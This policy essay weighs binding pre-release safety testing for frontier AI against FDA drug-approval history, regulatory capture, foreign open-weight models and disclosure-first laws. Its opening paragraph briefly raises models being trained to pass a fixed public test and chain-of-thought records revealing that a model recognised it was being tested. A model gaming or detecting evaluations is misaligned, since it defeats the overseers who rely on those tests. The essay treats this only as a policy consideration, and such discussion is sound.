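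Companies would probably train their models to pass a legally required test if it were fixed and public. The law could instead guarantee evaluators access that they now have to request. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended to senators that Congress require embedded evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, Roll Call reported. Those records might show, for example, that a model had recognised a test. Apollo would presumably get more work from such a rule, but the rule would help even if testing methods didn't improve.

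The burden of a testing requirement depends mostly on how many models it covers and how long it delays their release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would limit the damage if the law turned out to be a mistake, though seven years is a long time in AI.

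Supporters should compare a law with what the government does without one. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the administration kept its testing framework secret and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it. A law could at least give developers a known standard, a deadline and a right to appeal. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks, which many companies could tolerate, but an understaffed agency with a routine caseload could easily take longer.

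### Who wants binding tests

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, signed a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026 and published by ARI (2026). They wanted the government, instead of AI companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also asked for compulsory independent evaluation, including before companies use systems internally, and for states to stay free to add their own rules. The letter doesn't mention a power to refuse a release, although "enforceable" standards could include one.

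According to Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that month, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Accounts of what their bill would require before deployment differ in emphasis. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes developers submitting product information, while Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes them submitting models for testing.

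The bill also defines danger very broadly. It includes loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", according to Roll Call. No test before release could measure what a model will do to the labour market. Hawley also announced a separate bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, so he wants both testing and lawsuits.

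Senator Mark Warner's proposal for 45 days of early access is narrower. The Future of Life Institute signed the coalition letter, and its own December proposal would add a ban on the most dangerous systems. In 2024, the institute went further on the burden of proof, recommending that developers prove safety and net public benefit before release.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models on 8 December. He wants Congress to give an agency legal authority to impose safety standards, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and to hire more experts, AsiaOne reported. The comparison implies that the agency could block a model's release, since the FDA can keep a drug off the market. In 2023 Smith had called openly for "licensing". Microsoft could afford the compliance costs more easily than most competitors, which is a reason to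 examine the proposal's details carefully but not to dismiss it.

In June, Anthropic proposed a power to block or reverse dangerous deployments. Amodei signed the September accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. OpenAI's June plan would make evaluation compulsory but let the developer decide whether to deploy. After Altman declined to attend Hawley's hearing, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

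| Supporter | Testing or access before release | Power to refuse a release |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter | Compulsory independent evaluation | Not mentioned |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Compulsory federal programme | Only if the developer doesn't comply |
| Warner | 45 days' government access | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Compulsory independent testing | Ban on the most dangerous systems |
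| Smith | Compulsory testing | Implied by the comparison with the FDA |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing | Yes |
| OpenAI | Compulsory federal evaluation | No |

Public opinion is broadly sympathetic. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, The Straits Times reported. Neither figure shows whether people would prefer a duty to test or a power to refuse release.

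The choice between a duty to test alone and one backed by a power to refuse release depends largely on why a company would release a dangerous model. If it hasn't looked for the danger, a duty to test may be enough. OpenAI didn't test an update to GPT-4o for flattery, and a good test might have stopped its release. But a company may know about a danger and go ahead because it would otherwise lose customers to a rival. Publishing a bad result might embarrass it into waiting, especially if its customers are banks or hospitals that read safety reports, though most people who use a chatbot will never read one. Anyone who thinks competition is the main problem should therefore want a power to refuse as well as a duty to test.

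## The case against a binding condition

Most opponents of a binding condition argue that it would do more damage than the models it stopped, or that it would stop the wrong ones. Few claim that frontier models are harmless. Opponents come from both parties. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the June 2026 order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in 2025 to let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. A year later he was negotiating a draft that might have let the government block unsafe models, so people who dislike regulation don't always oppose a binding condition. Among Democrats, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed.

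### Drug approval and the cost of delay

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for "technological stagnation". Medicines are a good test of that claim because the United States has controlled their release since 1938 and made the rules much stricter in 1962.

The 1938 law followed a poisoning. A company had sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024). Congress then required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object within a fixed period, the company could go ahead, much as under OpenAI's plan for AI.

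The 1962 amendments removed that deadline and made companies prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). An average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a model from the earlier figures, in which companies introduced more drugs when the market for them had been growing. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the new law, so he blamed the law for the whole fall. He then compared what patients lost by not having the missing drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones, and estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

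Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that the law wasn't the only thing that had changed. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for pregnant women caused severe birth defects in Europe, had frightened doctors and companies everywhere. Both explanations applied equally to Britain, which didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British decline, they estimated that the 1962 law had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 2.3. That is probably too low, because British companies also designed drugs for the American market. Peltzman seems to have been right that the law greatly reduced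 innovation, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. According to Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, his critics also thought he had understated the law's benefits.

People often cite Peltzman's 1973 article for more than it showed. It measured mainly the cost of making companies prove that drugs work, and left safety to a longer study. Yet *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a commentary on the deaths that slow approval causes, credits the article with finding that the 1962 law hadn't measurably improved drug safety. Most proposed conditions on AI would cover only safety, which drug companies already had to show before 1962. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under that older law. AI Now wants AI developers to prove benefits too, which would make its version more vulnerable to Peltzman's objection.

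From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. The median review time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Danzon and Keuffel report the economist Mary Olson's estimate that the faster reviews led to 61% to 83% more reports of fatal reactions. But Olson also estimated that this harm offset only about 8% of the years of life patients gained from getting drugs sooner.

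That is strong evidence that delay can kill more people than haste. But the 8% doesn't apply to AI, because a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the company can withdraw it. The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each one does. Drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, the same commentary gives an optimal figure of about 24% to 28%. By the same logic, a regulator should be much stricter with a model that could kill people who never used it.

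Delay would also affect AI differently from drugs. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a 45-day wait would take up at least half the time between versions. If every version waited equally long, users would get each one 45 days later, but models would improve at the same pace. The pace would slow if companies developed fewer models, as they did with drugs. That seems less likely with AI, because testing a model has so far cost little compared with training it, while human trials make up a large part of the cost of a new drug. That cost had passed $1 billion by the mid-2000s.

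Developers would also learn less while they waited. OpenAI found out how flattering its GPT-4o update was only after millions of people had used it. A limited preview can reveal some problems, but probably not rare ones.

Officials also have a reason to be too slow. Congress will question them if they approve a product that kills people, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a product they delayed. The FDA has responded by creating faster routes to approval. More than half of the products it approved between 1980 and 2022 had at least one special designation or used an expedited route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. An AI regulator could similarly approve a minor update in days.

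Making developers wait means losing some lives and knowledge, so this objection applies to every condition that does so. Its strength depends on the condition's design, mainly on how many safe models it delays and for how long.

### Whether AI is enough like a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a well-known history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed chemical, but it's hard to say where one AI product ends and another begins. Researchers running a drug trial know roughly which harms to count, whereas nobody can list all the ways a model might cause harm or estimate how likely each one is. Harm from AI can also spread to people who never chose to use it, and many companies may help build and run one system. Carpenter and Ezell still think approval could become more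 workable with better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation.

Salvador is more optimistic. Training a frontier model already cost over $100 million in 2024, so a regulator would have few models to examine, and their developers build them in much the same way. Under his scheme, which follows aircraft certification, a developer would need permission before training, partly to protect the model from theft. It would agree on a list of requirements with the regulator during training, then run experiments to show that the model met each one. But Salvador admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for them, and a drug regulator could hardly work without their equivalents.

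Waiting for the science before requiring tests may be a mistake. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell its product without evidence will pay for the evidence. This argument is strong for questions that paid research can answer, such as how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, because no trial can measure how often it would occur.

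### Fixed costs and capture

Meeting a release condition costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one. If it cost $10 million per model, a company with $50 million in yearly revenue would spend 20% of that revenue on one release, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02%.

Medical devices provide some evidence of the effect. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) found that innovation increased, especially among smaller and less experienced companies, when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Fiedler reports that when the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, companies introduced 2.3 more new devices a year, compared with 0.5 before. Newcomers made about 30% of the devices.

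Rogers found no rise in severe adverse events, although Fiedler describes the earlier safety results for that change as mixed and somewhat noisy. The devices were also familiar. In slides on the study, Rogers calls checks before sale "compelling" for high-risk, radical technologies, and frontier AI is much closer to that description than these devices are. The evidence that approval keeps small companies out is therefore more relevant to AI than the evidence that relaxing approval is safe.

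Legislators can exempt small companies. The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). For a company just above that line, the $10 million would be 2% of revenue. But an exempt company could still build a dangerous model. An exemption also doesn't address the concern of Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who fears that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets.

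Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate. AI Now, which favors strong regulation, points to staff who move between the FDA and the drug industry, and to the company fees that fund the agency's reviews. The FDA has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay them. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On the left, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the June draft "a giveaway to the AI industry".

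The history of company lobbying doesn't fully fit this theory. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful models, and to require models to pass tests before release. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". If licensing were simply a way to shut out rivals, OpenAI should have wanted it more as competition grew.

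Industry fees haven't clearly made the FDA less fair either. Danzon and Keuffel report that Olson also found that some kinds of company got faster reviews before 1992 but lost this advantage once the fees began. An agency short of staff may favor companies that already know how to deal with it. Congress could fund an AI regulator without giving developers any say in its budget. The $100 million a year implied by the June draft is small compared with the FDA's 2024 budget of $7.2 billion.

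A well-designed condition can deal with most of the fixed costs. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because an AI regulator would have to hire many of its experts from the few companies it regulated, and some of those experts would expect to go back.

### The model and its use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that a test of the model measures the wrong thing. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a criminal from a marketing department. The harm depends on who sends the email and what it links to, so a filter on the recipient's computer has a better chance of stopping the attack than the model does.

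Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings. AI Now, on the other side of the debate, similarly thinks FDA-style review fits a finished application, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. For the underlying models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, where regulators look at risks to the whole system and plan for known kinds of crisis. It would also require developers to document their models and training data, so that reviewers could evaluate the products built on them.

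The objection is convincing when a harmful request looks just like a harmless one, as in much of cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The objection is weaker when the dangerous ability is rare. Someone who wants to make a pathogen to cause harm may lack only the knowledge, which the model could supply. They would still need a laboratory and practical skill, but a trial with novices can measure how much difference the model makes.

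This counts against a broad condition that relies on tests of the model alone to predict every harm. It mostly does not apply to a condition that covers a few rare and dangerous abilities and requires testing the safeguards as customers would meet them.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. The top American companies have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress, but the best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

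Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by six months. If the law blocks a dangerous American model, it prevents only six months of harm, because an equally capable Chinese model will then be available for download, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If the law delays a safe American model by 45 days, it uses up about a quarter of the American lead in what customers can buy, or half if the gap is three months.

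This is why Trump didn't want a "blocker" in the June order. But a company waiting for approval can still use its model internally to build the next one, so delaying a release needn't delay its research as much. Chinese companies must also pass tests before releasing models in China, though those tests mostly check for forbidden content.

An American condition could cover foreign services sold in the United States, but it couldn't reliably stop people from downloading foreign models. This gap reduces the value of any national condition, however well it is drafted. How much value remains depends on how people use the months it gains them.

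### Stronger defenses instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting more effort into making society resilient to attacks than into controlling who has powerful models. Better email filters, faster software repairs and checks on synthetic DNA orders protect against attacks that use foreign, stolen or downloaded models as well as American ones. Trump's June order moved in the same direction by telling several agencies to prioritize cybersecurity, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

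But defenders need time, and a release condition can give them some. They had Mythos Preview for only sixteen days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking. If repairing the worst flaws takes four months, that was about an eighth of the time they needed. A condition that bound every American company would give them the full four months if foreign models were six months behind.

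In biology, a few months may not be enough. Western countries authorized their first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and that was exceptionally fast. Screening DNA orders could help sooner, but one supplier that doesn't screen leaves a gap. Stronger defenses could therefore replace a release condition more easily for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

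The two policies also differ in who pays. A release condition puts most of the cost on the developer and its customers. If society relies on defense instead, hospitals, schools and small businesses have to spend more each time a new model makes attacks easier. A government could make developers contribute to that spending, but that would also require a law.

### A power to punish opponents

Officials who can refuse a release can also use that power to do favors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model before an election. The president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

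Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the center has reasons for its suspicion. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in June the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. The center accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate, but outsiders can't tell a security decision from revenge when the government doesn't publish its reasons.

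Republicans have as much to fear from a Democratic president, who might treat a chatbot's conservative answers as a safety problem. An official of either party can seriously harm a company without refusing a release, by requesting six more weeks of tests when the company replaces its model every two or three months. The company would struggle to prove a bad motive.

Supporters of a condition can reply that the government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without one. The center itself wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with required disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. A published standard would make an unfair refusal easier to see. Congress could also let an independent agency decide whether a model can be released, as some people suggested for the FDA after the political fights over COVID-19.

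These protections reduce the risk but don't remove it, so the objection counts against any condition that relies on an official's judgment. A fixed pass mark would leave less room for favoritism, but it would also prevent officials from responding to a danger the test wasn't designed to detect.

### Disclosure first

A rule written now may be wrong in two years. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Salvador notes that no model had exceeded that amount by August 2024. Trump repealed the order in January 2025. Mark and Scher (2025) call approval a sound way to restrict dangerous AI, but they concede in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency's procedures may be too slow for a field that changes this quickly.

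California chose to gather evidence first. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The legislature put much of this into SB 53. As Singer and colleagues describe the approach in *Trust but Verify*, the law lets companies design their own precautions, because they know the most about their models, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Officials then check what the companies say.

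This argument supports delaying a binding condition more than rejecting one. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they expect many governments to want assurance about testing before allowing a model's release. Someone also has to read what companies disclose. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that it's "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue it.

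A binding condition can let the tests change over time. FDA staff agree with each company on how to measure whether a particular drug works, and for cancer drugs they may accept tumor shrinkage as early evidence. Congress could likewise forbid the release of models that pose certain dangers and let an agency update the tests. This would address the worry about outdated tests, but the agency would have to work much faster than agencies usually do.

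The bigger problem with disclosure first is that a disaster usually prompts the second step. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a mass poisoning and the 1962 amendments after thalidomide. Mark and Scher add that the Federal Aviation Administration was created in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. If AI follows this pattern, starting with disclosure will mean waiting for a disaster. Rogers's work on devices suggests the opposite order, with strict checks while a technology is new and lighter ones once people understand it.

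Which order is better depends on how bad the first serious mistake is likely to be. Disclosure first is reasonable for harms that society can learn from, such as a chatbot that flatters people or a model that breaks into a few websites, but it is a poor way to learn about biological weapons. For harms in between, legislators could use the disclosure law to require an agency to propose a release condition after, say, two years, or sooner if incident reports showed that models were causing serious harm after passing their developers' tests.
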